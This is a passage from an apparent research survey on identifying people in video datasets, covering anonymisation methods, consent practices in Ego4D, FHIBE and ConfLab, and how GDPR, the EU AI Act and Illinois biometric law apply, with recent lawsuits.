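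| Shuffled, 8-pixel squares | 64.4% | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Shuffled, 4-pixel squares | 63.1% | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Blurring the whole person lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for blurring only faces in AViD. The true drop is probably a few points smaller, because Ansari trained the model for 15 rounds on the clear videos and only five on the others. The background also contributed to accuracy, which fell from 64.4% to 53.5% when Ansari blacked out everything around the shuffled 8-pixel squares.

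The accuracy figures are more useful than the privacy scores, because the benchmark doesn't test whether anyone could identify the people. The edge version gets the best privacy score because it looks least like the original. But a moving outline is close to what a gait recogniser uses, so this version may be one of the easier ones to identify people from.

Ansari also checked whether software could still detect faces in the shuffled clips. It couldn't in about 89% of cases, but most of the faces it did find were still very similar to the originals, so the shuffling had hidden almost nothing for those people. Ansari plans to test later whether a model can identify the people from their movements.

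### When the name stays attached

All these methods change only how a person looks. If a clip still has the caption "Ana Silva, nurse", viewers can tell who she is even after her body has been replaced.

If someone ran MOSAIC on CrossOmni's television clips, a biography that mentions brown pants would no longer match the clothes on screen. But other characters would still address the person by name, the subtitles would still name the speaker, and the biography would still give the birthdate. A true biography could also match what the person does. If it says that someone won a certain race in 2019, a video of that finish would still identify the winner, even with a stranger's body in the winner's place.

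Written names need a separate tool. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data*, trained a model to find names, birthdates, addresses and five other kinds of private text in still pictures, so that software can cover them. The model was very accurate, but the tests used invented details that the researchers had printed over the pictures. A creased name badge in a moving video would probably be harder to detect. Names in a separate subtitle file, a file name or a biography need their own search.

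People could also be identified by voice if the publisher keeps the soundtrack, because ReGenHuman, StablePrivacy and MOSAIC alter only the picture. A speaker-recognition model could compare the voice with other recordings, and a friend might recognise it immediately. Removing the sound prevents this, but the clip can then no longer be used to train a model to connect speech with video.

Replacing someone's body also does little to protect them if the original video is still public. The altered version has the same background, camera movements and timing, so someone could use these to look for the original television episode or YouTube video and see the real person. Sun and colleagues advise publishers to keep the original footage private, which is impossible for a dataset made from television programmes that millions of people have already watched.

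## Recording people with their consent

Researchers have less need to blur or replace people who have agreed to be shown. The datasets Ego4D, FHIBE and ConfLab show how researchers have asked for permission and what they did about people who hadn't given it. None of the three publishes names with biographies, so a dataset that did would need broader consent.

### First-person video from nine countries

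Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021) collected 3,670 hours of video for *Ego4D* from 931 people who wore head-mounted cameras while they cooked, worked, shopped or played games. Facebook and 13 universities took part, and each partner set its own privacy policy. In general, camera wearers gave informed consent, could withdraw at any time, and could review their video and remove parts of it.

A head-mounted camera rarely films its wearer's face, but it films everyone the wearer looks at. In private places, the teams could ask everyone present for consent, and 612 hours of the video show people who agreed to have their faces left unblurred. In public places, the usual rule was to blur faces and other identifying details. Procedures varied from site to site.

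| Site | Before recording | After recording |
|---|---|---|
| Bristol | Participants read an information sheet, had a video call and signed a form before receiving a camera | Researchers found that 36% of the videos needed identifying details removed |
| Hyderabad | Local coordinators recruited people in five Indian states | The coordinators sent the consent forms and video to the university, which checked each video by hand |
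| Indiana | Researchers asked participants not to film other people or say surnames | Participants received a copy and could have parts blurred or cut |
| Minnesota | Researchers explained the study in an online meeting | Researchers checked every second for number plates, phone screens and card numbers |
| Facebook | Paid participants agreed to share their data and acted out daily life in staged flats and shops, with fake bills and emails | Faces stayed visible |

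Minnesota also treated bystanders differently. Its ethics board let the team film people in shops, parks and concerts without asking them, because the team recorded only what anyone there could see and didn't interact with them. So whether a passer-by's face stayed visible could depend on which university supplied the camera. The board's reasoning is less convincing for a video that other people can download and search with a face encoder than for a researcher who watches a crowd and takes notes.

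To remove identifying details from video, Carnegie Mellon University used software to detect faces and number plates, and reviewers then rejected false alarms and marked whatever the software had missed. This took 780 hours of labour for 500 hours of video. At some sites, reviewers also had to find tattoos, written names and phone screens by hand, and an hour of outdoor footage could take ten hours to process.

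Ego4D also comes with 3.85 million sentences describing what people do. The annotators called the camera wearer "C" and used other letters for everyone else, as in "C passes a card to Y", so the text describes people in detail without naming them.

Researchers who want the video have to sign a licence. This can give the project a record of who has copies, but it doesn't make anyone in the video harder to recognise.

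*Ego-OSCAR* (2026), a newer first-person collection with 1,462 recording sessions, follows a similar approach. Its contributors filmed their own routines in places where the owner had given permission. Household members and visitors still appear, so software blurs faces and screens before release. Scrambled codes replace contributors' names. If someone's code stays the same in every session, a person who recognises them once can find all their other recordings.

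### What Sony paid for consent

FHIBE contains photographs instead of video, but Sony's researchers documented its consent process in unusual detail. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents the dataset's 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Developers can use them to test whether a model works equally well for different groups of people.

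Participants sent in pictures of themselves through three companies that recruit people online. Before they started, they saw a project page describing the risks, the pay and the plan to publish their pictures. The consent form explained that the data included biometric and sensitive information, how others would use it, and what rights participants had. They also had to pass a short English test, since the forms were in English.

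Participants described their own age, ancestry and pronouns, which made the labels more accurate than a stranger's guesses. This also let participants know which facts about them the dataset would include. The researchers kept some details, such as height, disability and pregnancy, out of the published records and reported only totals for them.

The recruitment companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people in the pictures was 12 times that. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money. If they do, Sony removes their pictures and, if possible, replaces them with pictures of someone similar.

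A second person in a picture also had to sign a form. The researchers used a diffusion model to paint background over bystanders who hadn't signed one, then checked the results by hand. They removed people or identifying details from about 10% of the pictures, and this made no significant difference in the four tasks they tested.

The companies delivered 28,703 pictures for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Sony spent roughly another $450,000 on checks, lawyers and a data platform. The total was about $380 per person in the final dataset, apparently not counting the salaries of the 25 employees who worked on it at least part-time.

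Even this didn't guarantee that everyone had agreed. Sony rejected 5,855 pictures, a fifth of those delivered, because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because they might show someone other than the person who had sent them in. The researchers then searched the web for pictures of 400 of the remaining people, found matches for 14 and removed them too. A match doesn't prove fraud, because people can post their own photographs online. But if matches are as common among the people they didn't search for, more than 50 others also have matching pictures online, and some of them may not have agreed to be in FHIBE.

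Xiang and colleagues suspect that good pay attracted some of the fraud. The companies offered more for participants who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to send in an older stranger's photo. Requiring participants to take new pictures in a particular pose would make this harder, but would also make the pictures less varied.

Developers may also use a test set recorded with consent to test models trained on images of people who didn't consent. Two of the three face-verification models in the FHIBE experiments were trained on a version of MS-Celeb-1M, which was compiled without asking its subjects for consent.

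### A conference where people know each other

To study how people behave in real conversations, *ConfLab* (Raman, Vargas-Quiros and colleagues, 2022) recorded 48 researchers at a networking event during a conference in Nice in October 2019. Overhead cameras filmed for about 45 minutes, while badges recorded each person's movements, low-quality sound and distance from other badges.

To avoid publishing faces, the team released the video shot from directly overhead but withheld footage from the corner cameras. It also kept private the portraits that annotators used to match people with their badges. After talking with one of the conference chairs, it decided not to ask about gender, ethnicity or country of origin.

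Participants are still recognisable. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows them could identify them in the video, and that others could do so with public photographs from the conference. For example, if the overhead video shows someone in a yellow jacket with a large bag, the official photographer may have taken a picture of the same jacket and bag that evening, with the face visible and the name in the caption. Pictures from the same event also made people with blacked-out heads so easy to recognise in the Flickr albums.

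A colleague who recognised a participant in the data could learn whom they stood with, how they moved and, for 16 minutes, when they appeared to be speaking. Raman and colleagues suggest using the data to study dominance, influence and rapport, which might also interest a participant's future employer.

The consent form assured participants that the data would "never be linked" with their identity. The researchers couldn't promise this, because they couldn't control whether colleagues would recognise the participants. It would have been more accurate to tell participants that the team wouldn't publish their names but that people who knew them might recognise them.

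The licence forbids re-identifying anyone and limits the data to academic research. FHIBE also bans re-identification. Such a ban gives the dataset's owner grounds to act against a research group that publishes an identification. It does little to stop someone from comparing two pictures on their own computer, because nobody else would know. It also can't prevent a reader from recognising a friend by chance.

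### What a person with a biography would have to agree to

Suppose a researcher wants to film Ana, a nurse, and publish the video with her biography. The biography includes her birthplace, her employer and the fact that she met her husband, Ben, when both were being treated for alcoholism.

Ana's agreement to be filmed would cover her face, voice and way of moving. The researcher would also have to show her the biography so that she could correct it or remove facts she didn't want to share. If a language model had invented parts of it, as in CrossOmni, she would need to know that, because viewers might believe those parts.

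Ana would then have to agree to the link between her picture and the facts about her. Her picture might be on the hospital's website and her birthplace on a school reunion page, and she might not mind either being public. But the dataset would let someone who had only seen her on a bus find out where she was born and where she works. Keeping the picture and the facts in separate files wouldn't fully prevent this if both included her name, because a model can combine facts it learned separately.

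Later uses of a recording need separate consent. Ana might accept a test of whether models can match her to her biography but refuse to let a company train a face encoder on her video. Similarly, FHIBE's users may not train models on it, except for tools that reduce bias, according to Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?*. The ConfLab consent form allowed sharing only for research with a substantially similar purpose.

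Ana can't agree on Ben's behalf. He isn't in the video, but anyone who identifies her also learns about his treatment. The researcher would have to ask him or leave that sentence out. Reviewers can easily overlook people like Ben because, unlike bystanders, they don't appear in the picture. Some CVs in CommonPool similarly disclosed the birth dates of applicants' children.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

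A model can also infer facts that aren't in the biography. For *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about what vision-language models might infer from the interviewees' social media videos. Eight feared that a model could identify them and expose their personal details, which might lead to harassment or stalking. Seven worried about scams or unwanted advertising, and six about surveillance and the loss of anonymity.

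One participant pointed out that a graduation photo could reveal their university and graduation year. Another worried that a model might wrongly describe them as a local Indian interested in Buddhism because of a video filmed near the Batu Caves.

Most participants tried to protect themselves by choosing carefully what to post, and seven hid or removed sensitive parts. Some doubted that this would work against a powerful model, and one said that hiding everything in a video of several minutes was too much effort. Whether participants objected depended on the kind of information. One didn't mind a model treating them as a student or a keen runner, if this led to useful recommendations, but didn't want advertisers to have their phone number.

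Zhang and colleagues recommend asking for separate permission for different kinds of inference. This would suit a biography dataset too. Ana could allow a model to infer her job from her uniform but not her health from how she walks. But a permission form can't list every inference a future model could make, so a general limit on use would probably protect her better than a long list of checkboxes.

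The study is small, and most of the participants were students. It describes their fears but doesn't measure how often these things happen. They were also talking about videos they had chosen to post, and a bystander in someone else's video has even less control.

### Changing one's mind

The right to withdraw protects people much less if it ends before they know what they have agreed to. ConfLab's participants could have their data deleted until January 2020, three months after the event. The researchers released the dataset in June 2022, so participants could not see what strangers would receive until more than two years after the deadline.

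Even within the deadline, the form guaranteed only that a person's face would be blurred, not that they would be removed from the video. Most of the released video was shot from overhead, so blurring faces would have changed little. Removing one person from a group conversation is difficult because it damages the recording of everyone else. A team could paint the person out, as Sony did with bystanders, or discard that part of the video.

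FHIBE has no deadline, but its researchers still depend on users to delete their copies. Sony now distributes the dataset through Mozilla Data Collective instead of its own site. In a notice on the old site, Sony AI tells earlier users that their licence has ended and that they must delete every copy. This is clearer than Microsoft's silent removal of MS-Celeb-1M, but Sony has no obvious way to check that people have complied, and copies of withdrawn datasets tend to stay in use.

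Mozilla may also tell Sony who has downloaded FHIBE. With such a list, a dataset's owner could write to every user when someone withdraws and ask them to confirm that they have deleted that person's pictures. The message wouldn't reach anyone who got a copy from another user, but it would be much better than a notice that users have to find for themselves.

Withdrawal is harder to honor once a model has been trained on the data, because deleting Ana's video and biography wouldn't remove their influence on the model. Before she agrees to take part, she should be told that withdrawing may not affect existing models. Banning training on the data avoids most of this problem and is easy to accept for a test set, but it would defeat the purpose of a training set.

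### Who feels able to refuse

Consent means less if refusing is awkward. The ConfLab event was called "Meet the Chairs!", and the conference's organisers and chairs helped advertise it. Newcomers who wanted to meet senior people in the field had a reason to take part that was unrelated to sharing data. Nobody had to attend, and the researchers explained the recording in advance, so the pressure was probably mild. It would be stronger if an employer filmed its staff.

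Family and friends can also find it hard to refuse. The Ego4D team at the University of Catania began by recruiting relatives, friends and acquaintances of its own students and staff. Several American teams recorded members of the same household together, and one keen member may have persuaded the others to take part.

To reduce this kind of pressure, Sony told the recruitment companies not to reward participants for bringing in others and not to help people sign up, so that nobody would rush them through the consent form. But the pay, at twelve times the minimum wage, can also put pressure on people. Someone who badly needs the money may agree to publish a picture that they would otherwise keep private. Letting people keep the money if they withdraw is a better answer than paying less, which wouldn't be fairer. They can then change their mind without having to pay anything back.

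People who agree to be recorded also differ from those who refuse. Ego4D's camera wearers lived mainly in cities and university towns, and everyone in ConfLab was attending a scientific conference. Someone hiding from a violent former partner would have good reason to refuse all three projects. A biography dataset would probably be even more skewed, because people who want to hide a conviction or an illness would either decline to take part or leave it out. A model tested only on volunteers could then look safer than it is, because the test would contain few of the facts that do the most harm when revealed.

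Consent can also make the pictures less varied. People in FHIBE tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, and many models did better on it than on pictures collected from the web.

### Is consent possible at web scale?

Developers of large models can reply that they need far more pictures than anyone could get permission for, and FHIBE's costs support this. At $10.75 a picture, the 12.8 billion samples in CommonPool would cost about $138 billion. Many of those pictures show no people and would not need consent of this kind, but finding and asking everyone in the rest would still be impossible. Xiang and colleagues themselves say that collecting data this way on the scale needed for training requires further research.

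This argument is strong for general collections of web pictures but weak for datasets that link people to biographies. CrossOmni has only 4,147 clips, and many of them show the same actors. At FHIBE's cost per person, a dataset of 1,000 people would cost about $380,000. Video and biographies would add to that, but a large company could afford it. Recording that many people is also feasible, since 14 teams recorded more than 900 people for Ego4D in about two years.

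Developers can still help people they can't contact for consent by collecting less about them, for instance by masking names in captions and leaving out CVs.

The difficulty of asking people for consent doesn't show that they would have given it. Collecting pictures from the web is cheap partly because collectors don't pay the people in them or tell them they are included.

### What researchers have to disclose

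A datasheet is a document that answers standard questions about how a dataset was made and how others should use it. Raman and colleagues followed the template in *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues. One of its questions is whether anyone could identify the people in the data "in combination with other data". This is the right question for a biography dataset, because a staff page may be all someone needs to identify the person in a video without a name.

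Other questions cover whether the data is sensitive, whether people knew about the collection and agreed to it, and whether they can change their minds. Raman and colleagues answered that they hadn't analysed how the dataset might affect the people in it, and hadn't told participants of any limit on how long they would keep the data. A team can still publish after giving such answers, but the datasheet lets readers see the gaps. The template has no question about people like Ben, who appear only in someone else's biography, but one would be easy to add.

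Conferences can go further because they can reject papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, published a code of ethics in 2023. Under the code, authors who create a dataset of real people should get those people's explicit consent or explain why they couldn't. They should also include as little identifying information as possible unless the people have agreed to its use, and avoid using datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them.

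The option to explain leaves room for the web-scale argument, so much depends on how critically reviewers read the explanation.

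## European and Illinois law on identifying people from video

Unlike a conference, which can reject a paper, regulators and courts can sometimes make people delete a dataset or compensate those in it. The European Union and the US state of Illinois both have strict laws that can apply to identifying people from video. European law covers nearly all information about people who could be identified, and mostly relies on regulators for enforcement. The Illinois law covers a short list of bodily measurements and lets people sue for a fixed sum if a company collects those measurements without written permission.

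### Personal and biometric data in the EU

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies to personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable living person, even if it doesn't include a name. If someone could single out a person in a video, directly or by combining the video with other information, the video is personal data about that person. A biography of the person is also personal data, even if parts of it are wrong.

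Biometric data is a much narrower category. Under the definition explained in Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, data has to meet three conditions:

- It comes from specific technical processing.
- It relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.
- It allows or confirms the unique identification of that person.

The embedding that a face encoder computes from an ordinary video of Ana's face is therefore biometric data, but the video itself isn't. Walking is a behavioural characteristic, so a gait embedding that can identify her should also count as biometric data.

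Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify someone uniquely, unless an exception applies. It gives the same protection to information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, as Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* sets out. A biography can therefore fall under Article 9 even without face recognition. For instance, the sentence about Ana and Ben's treatment is health data about both of them.

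### Grounds for building a dataset

The GDPR requires anyone who processes personal data to have a legal ground for doing so. A researcher who films volunteers will usually ask for their consent, which must be informed, specific and freely given. Volunteers must also be able to withdraw consent without being penalised. If a single signature covers several uses when it would make sense to ask about each one separately, the consent is presumed not to be freely given.

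Someone who collects clips from the web hasn't asked the people in them for consent, so the collector would probably claim a legitimate interest. That interest must be weighed against the interests of the people in the clips, taking into account what they could reasonably expect. An actor in a popular series can expect critics and film scholars to study the episodes, but a shopper in the background of a stranger's YouTube video can hardly expect someone to train a model to identify her employer.

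A builder who uses a face encoder to find the right clips, as was done for VoxCeleb, also needs an exception to Article 9. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers data that the person has manifestly made public, but a clip uploaded by someone else doesn't qualify. It is also doubtful that posting a selfie makes public the embedding that software can compute from it. A research exception exists too, but it requires a basis in EU or national law, so its availability can differ between countries.

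The GDPR makes other allowances for research. People can consent to an area of research when the exact purpose isn't yet known, and researchers can generally reuse data collected for another reason. They don't have to notify each person if this would take disproportionate effort, and they can refuse to delete data if deleting it would seriously impair the research. A university lab would still need a legal ground to process the data.

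Private individuals get a broader exemption, for purely personal or household activities. But in a 2014 case about a home security camera, the EU's Court of Justice held that filming the public street went beyond a household activity. Someone who uses smart glasses to look up strangers might therefore be breaking the law, and the exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies the service.

### When is a video anonymous?

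The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information. To decide whether a video is anonymous, the publisher has to consider every means anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify the people in it, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. Blurring faces will usually fail this test, because clothes, companions and gait stay visible. Replacing the whole body is more promising, but a publisher would have trouble arguing that a method like MOSAIC makes video anonymous if a ready-made recogniser still matched about a quarter of the clips.

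Replacing names with codes isn't enough either if someone could use additional information to work out who the people are. In September 2025 the Court of Justice qualified this rule in a case involving the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority. It held that coded data isn't automatically personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way of identifying anyone. That could help a hospital that sends coded recordings of patients walking to a single contractor, but it helps much less with a dataset like ConfLab, whose recipients may include the participants' colleagues.

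A model's parameters can also contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant. A model that can name a private person from a picture would probably not meet this standard. A regulator could then order the developer to fix or delete the model. Ma and colleagues' experiments suggest that removing one person from a model would be hard.

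### Amendments under negotiation

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under one of these changes, whether information counted as personal data would have depended on who held it. A company with street footage and no names could then have argued more easily that the footage wasn't personal data for that company, even if someone else could identify the pedestrians.

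According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the European Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that the new definition would probably increase legal uncertainty. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, then dropped the definition from its draft. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, notes in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council also removed a proposed definition of scientific research.

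Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the Council was still negotiating in June 2026. The Council's draft of 21 May had deleted three of the Commission's four main GDPR reforms. The 2016 definitions were therefore still in force then, and the one most relevant to video seemed likely to survive.

A separate proposal to amend the EU's AI Act moved faster, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. The Commission's proposal left the Act's ban on scraping images of faces unchanged.

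### The ban on scraping faces

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the GDPR, the ban has no exception for a legitimate interest.

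The EU's ban on untargeted scraping does not cover scraping that looks for specific people or a group defined in advance, according to European Commission guidelines from February 2025. VoxCeleb's software started from a list of names, so a similar project might fall outside the ban. The same argument would be much weaker for a list of a million names, like that of MS-Celeb-1M.

The guidelines also exclude from the ban collections that serve only to train or test models and don't identify anyone. The Act itself exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. The ban covers only facial images, so it wouldn't stop anyone from building a database of gaits or voices.

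### Clearview AI and a fine that is hard to collect

Clearview AI is an American company that scraped billions of photos from the web and sells searches of them, mainly to police. In September 2024, before the AI Act's ban applied, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined it €30.5 million under the GDPR. The regulator found that Clearview had turned people's faces into biometric codes without a legal ground, hadn't properly informed them, and hadn't answered people's requests to see their data. It also threatened up to €5.1 million in further penalties if the violations continued.

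Clearview replied that the GDPR didn't apply to it and the decision was unenforceable, because it had no office or customers in the EU. Its claim about the GDPR is doubtful, since the law also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. But a Dutch regulator can't easily collect money from a company that keeps its assets and database in the United States.

Other European regulators had already fined Clearview, but the company hadn't changed its conduct. The Dutch authority therefore said it would investigate whether it could hold the directors personally liable. It also warned Dutch organisations that using Clearview was illegal. That warning is probably more effective than the fine because the regulator can punish organisations in the Netherlands, but it doesn't remove Dutch faces from Clearview's gallery.

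### The Illinois act

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) limits biometric identifiers to retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs, demographic data, descriptions of tattoos, and physical descriptions such as height or hair colour. It also protects information based on an identifier and used to identify a person.

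Courts have mostly rejected companies' argument that measurements taken from a photograph should be exempt because photographs themselves are exempt. In a 2017 case against Google, a federal judge in Chicago reasoned that a scan of face geometry counts as a biometric identifier whether it comes from a live face or a picture. So a face embedding computed from a video frame can be a biometric identifier, even though the frame itself isn't.

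Before a company collects an identifier, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. The act also prohibits selling or otherwise profiting from the data, with no exception for consent, so on a plain reading a company couldn't sell a gallery of face embeddings even if everyone in it had signed a release.

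People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, or for their actual losses if those are higher. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that they don't have to prove any harm beyond the violation itself.

Suppose a company computes face embeddings from 20 clips of each of 10,000 people in Illinois, without a release. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided that every scan was a separate violation, so at $1,000 per negligent violation the company could have owed $200 million for 200,000 scans. The legislature changed the rule in 2024, and a person can now recover only once for repeated collection by the same method. The company would now owe $10 million for negligence, or $50 million if it had acted recklessly.

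The act doesn't apply to state and local government agencies or to contractors working for them, so it gives no protection against the Chicago police. It also exempts financial institutions that are subject to a federal privacy law. Judges have applied this exemption to some universities because they administer student loans.

### Does a face scan have to identify someone?

Several companies have argued that their software detects or sorts faces without identifying anyone. In 2024 a federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument. Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account, sued Meta because Facebook had scanned his face in friends' photos to check whether it matched a user's. The court ruled for Meta because the resulting "face signatures" couldn't identify him.

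That reasoning weakens bystanders' claims, since software often scans a bystander's face and finds no match in the gallery. The unmatched faces in NameTag's folder would support a stronger claim, because the app was set up to keep them.

Rulings from 2026 point in different directions:

- On 20 February, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel ruled that Illinois law governs a suit over Facebook Messenger, although Meta's terms of service specify California law. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Messenger Biometric Privacy Suit Will Stay in Illinois* (2026) reports that she found Illinois had the greater interest in the case. Earlier, she had let the claims proceed partly because names and face scans were allegedly linked when people set up accounts, according to JD Supra's *Meta's Bid to Dismiss Biometric Privacy Class Action Rejected*.
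- On 17 April, another judge dismissed a suit over an app for sharing photos of events at Northwestern University. She found that the plaintiff hadn't adequately alleged that the app collected biometric identifiers, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (2026).
- In June, a judge allowed a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app to go ahead, according to Bilyk (2026), in *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*.
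- A California judge let an Illinois woman's claims about voiceprints continue because it was still in dispute whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* describes that ruling.

None of these 2026 rulings found that a company had broken the law, but they suggest that a plaintiff has a better chance if the company can connect a face or voice with an account, which usually has a name on it.

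### The suits over AI training

The claims in these suits are allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on whether they are true.

On 4 September 2026, parents and children from Illinois and California sued Meta in federal court in Chicago. Their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), say that Meta used Facebook and Instagram pictures to train and test NameTag and the image generators Emu and Muse Image. They allege that training created and stored biometric information about the people in the pictures, without the notice and consent that Illinois requires. The families want to represent everyone in the United States whose image has been uploaded to these platforms since September 2021, with separate classes for the two states.

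Meta calls the suit meritless and points out that it never shipped NameTag to consumers, according to The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026). The fact that NameTag never shipped is a weak defense against the Illinois claim, because the act regulates collecting face scans whether or not the company releases a product. But the plaintiffs still have to show that Meta made such scans from their pictures.

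Meta has since asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss a suit that appears to be this one. One of its arguments, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, is that the plaintiffs can't show Meta used their specific photos. Hintersdorf and colleagues' test was meant to help with this problem, but it isn't designed for image generators.

The second argument is that Meta is exempt because it has a financial services subsidiary. This has some basis in the text, since the act mentions affiliates of financial institutions. But if the argument succeeded, any technology company with a payments business could try the same defence, and the act would be much weaker against the companies that hold the most face data.

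Meta has previously settled biometric data claims for $650 million in an Illinois class action and $1.4 billion with Texas, according to AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. These settlements cost Meta far more than the Dutch fine would cost Clearview, though they don't establish that the claims were true.

In October, Cesar Padilla, an Illinois resident, brought a proposed class action over the chatbot Grok. He had uploaded selfies and asked for images such as a professional headshot. According to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026), he alleges that Grok collected and kept faceprints without written consent. The case may again depend on whether software that finds a face's features in order to edit it legally counts as scanning the face's geometry. Grok's operator could easily ask users for consent before they upload a selfie, but it couldn't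 ask the other people in their pictures.

### Bystanders filmed by glasses and robots

Wearers of Meta's glasses sued the company in federal court in California in March 2026. They allege that Meta advertised the glasses as private but sent recordings to contractors, who viewed and labelled them for AI training. One of the March complaints, *Beltran et al v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2026), refers to footage of people in bedrooms and bathrooms.

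On 31 August the plaintiffs amended their complaint to add claims for people who had never worn the glasses but had been filmed by them. They argue that even a bystander who agrees to be recorded can't have agreed to the later collection and inspection of the video, because nobody told the bystander about it. Meta disputes the allegations, according to Fortune's *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026). MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) reports that more wearers had sued by late September.

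These claims are mainly about recording, disclosure and human review, so they could succeed even if Meta never computed a face embedding. A claim based on face scans under the Illinois act would fail in that case.

Two suits filed in Chicago on 9 October do rely on that act. They accuse Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics of using delivery robots to scan customers' faces and hands, and of training AI on the data. The complaints also say the robots scan people they pass on the pavement. Coco says it has collected no biometric data in Chicago, and Serve says its systems aren't designed to identify individuals (Oberoi, *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies*). If the act required written consent to detect a pedestrian, no robot could legally use a pavement, so a court will probably want evidence of something more, such as a stored measurement of a particular face.

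### Three datasets under both laws

The table gives the likely result for three kinds of dataset. It assumes that each law applies to whoever builds or uses the dataset.

| Dataset | GDPR | AI Act's scraping ban | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television clips with invented biographies | Personal data about the actors, probably not biometric | Probably doesn't apply | Applies only if someone scans faces or voices |
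| Scraped clips with true biographies | Personal data, with Article 9 covering face matching and sensitive facts | Applies to untargeted scraping for a face recognition database | Requires a written release before any face scan |
| Consented recordings | Lawful if the consent covers each use | Doesn't apply | Requires a written release with a purpose and time limit |

The GDPR covers television clips even when the people in them are given invented biographies, because viewers can still identify the actors. However, CrossOmni's descriptions of clothes aren't biometric data, and a European lab that used the dataset to test a model would have a fairly strong claim to a legitimate interest. A lab outside the EU that studied American actors might not have to comply with the GDPR.

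Guests who play themselves are a harder case. An invented life story attached to Wil Wheaton would be inaccurate personal data, which he could ask a lab covered by the GDPR to correct or erase. The GDPR wouldn't protect Stephen Hawking, because it doesn't apply to people who have died.

Anyone in the EU building a dataset from scraped clips would need a legal ground for using the video and each biography, plus an Article 9 exception for any face matching or sensitive facts. A collection of government ministers' speeches, with their official careers, might qualify. A collection of nurses with their home towns and relationships almost certainly wouldn't, because people who appear in a hospital's recruitment video don't expect that use.

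In Illinois, the same builder could collect the clips and biographies without a release, as long as nobody scanned a face or took a voiceprint. The builder would owe damages under the biometric act for running a face encoder on the clips without a release. The act doesn't cover publishing Ana's birthplace beside her picture, though she might have a claim under another law.

The GDPR and the Illinois act both allow recordings made with consent, but they differ on consent that an employer requires. The Illinois act accepts a release that an employee signs as a condition of the job. Under the GDPR, consent isn't freely given if the person would suffer for refusing, so an employer that filmed its staff would probably need another legal basis.

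The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, so ConfLab's three-month deadline for deletion would be hard to defend if consent were the only legal ground. Illinois law requires companies to destroy face scans no later than three years after their last interaction with the person, which is too soon for a dataset that researchers want to use for a decade. A company could avoid this deadline by publishing the video without embeddings, but every user who computed them would then need their own release.

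### A match without a face template

Many methods that identify people without using their faces fall outside the biometric rules. In the table, we assume that each method can pick out one person.

| What the match relies on | Personal data in the EU | Biometric data in the EU | Biometric identifier in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face embedding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gait embedding | Yes | Probably | No |
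| Description of height, hair and build | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Description of clothes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Name spoken in the soundtrack | Yes | No | No |

In the EU, the written description that let Gemini name the fitness YouTuber became personal data once it could be used to identify him. It probably wasn't biometric data, because a tight grey T-shirt isn't a characteristic of his body and a full beard is too common to single him out. Whoever used the description would need a legal ground but no Article 9 exception. The Illinois act explicitly excludes physical descriptions, so nobody would have to ask his permission there.

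The line is less clear when software turns a description into numbers (an embedding), as Aufschläger and colleagues' system did with pedestrians. That is specific technical processing, and some of the details are physical. But the system usually ranked the wrong person first, and the GDPR doesn't say how accurate a method must be to allow unique identification. If a better model were right 95% of the time, a regulator would have more reason to call the embedding biometric, even if the model still relied mostly on backpacks and shirts.

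Vision-language models raise a similar question because they process the whole picture when naming a celebrity, and may not produce a separate face template for a court to examine. An Illinois plaintiff would have to show that some of the numbers inside the model amount to a scan of face geometry. The developer could reply that the model identified the person from the setting, such as a golf course, rather than from the face.

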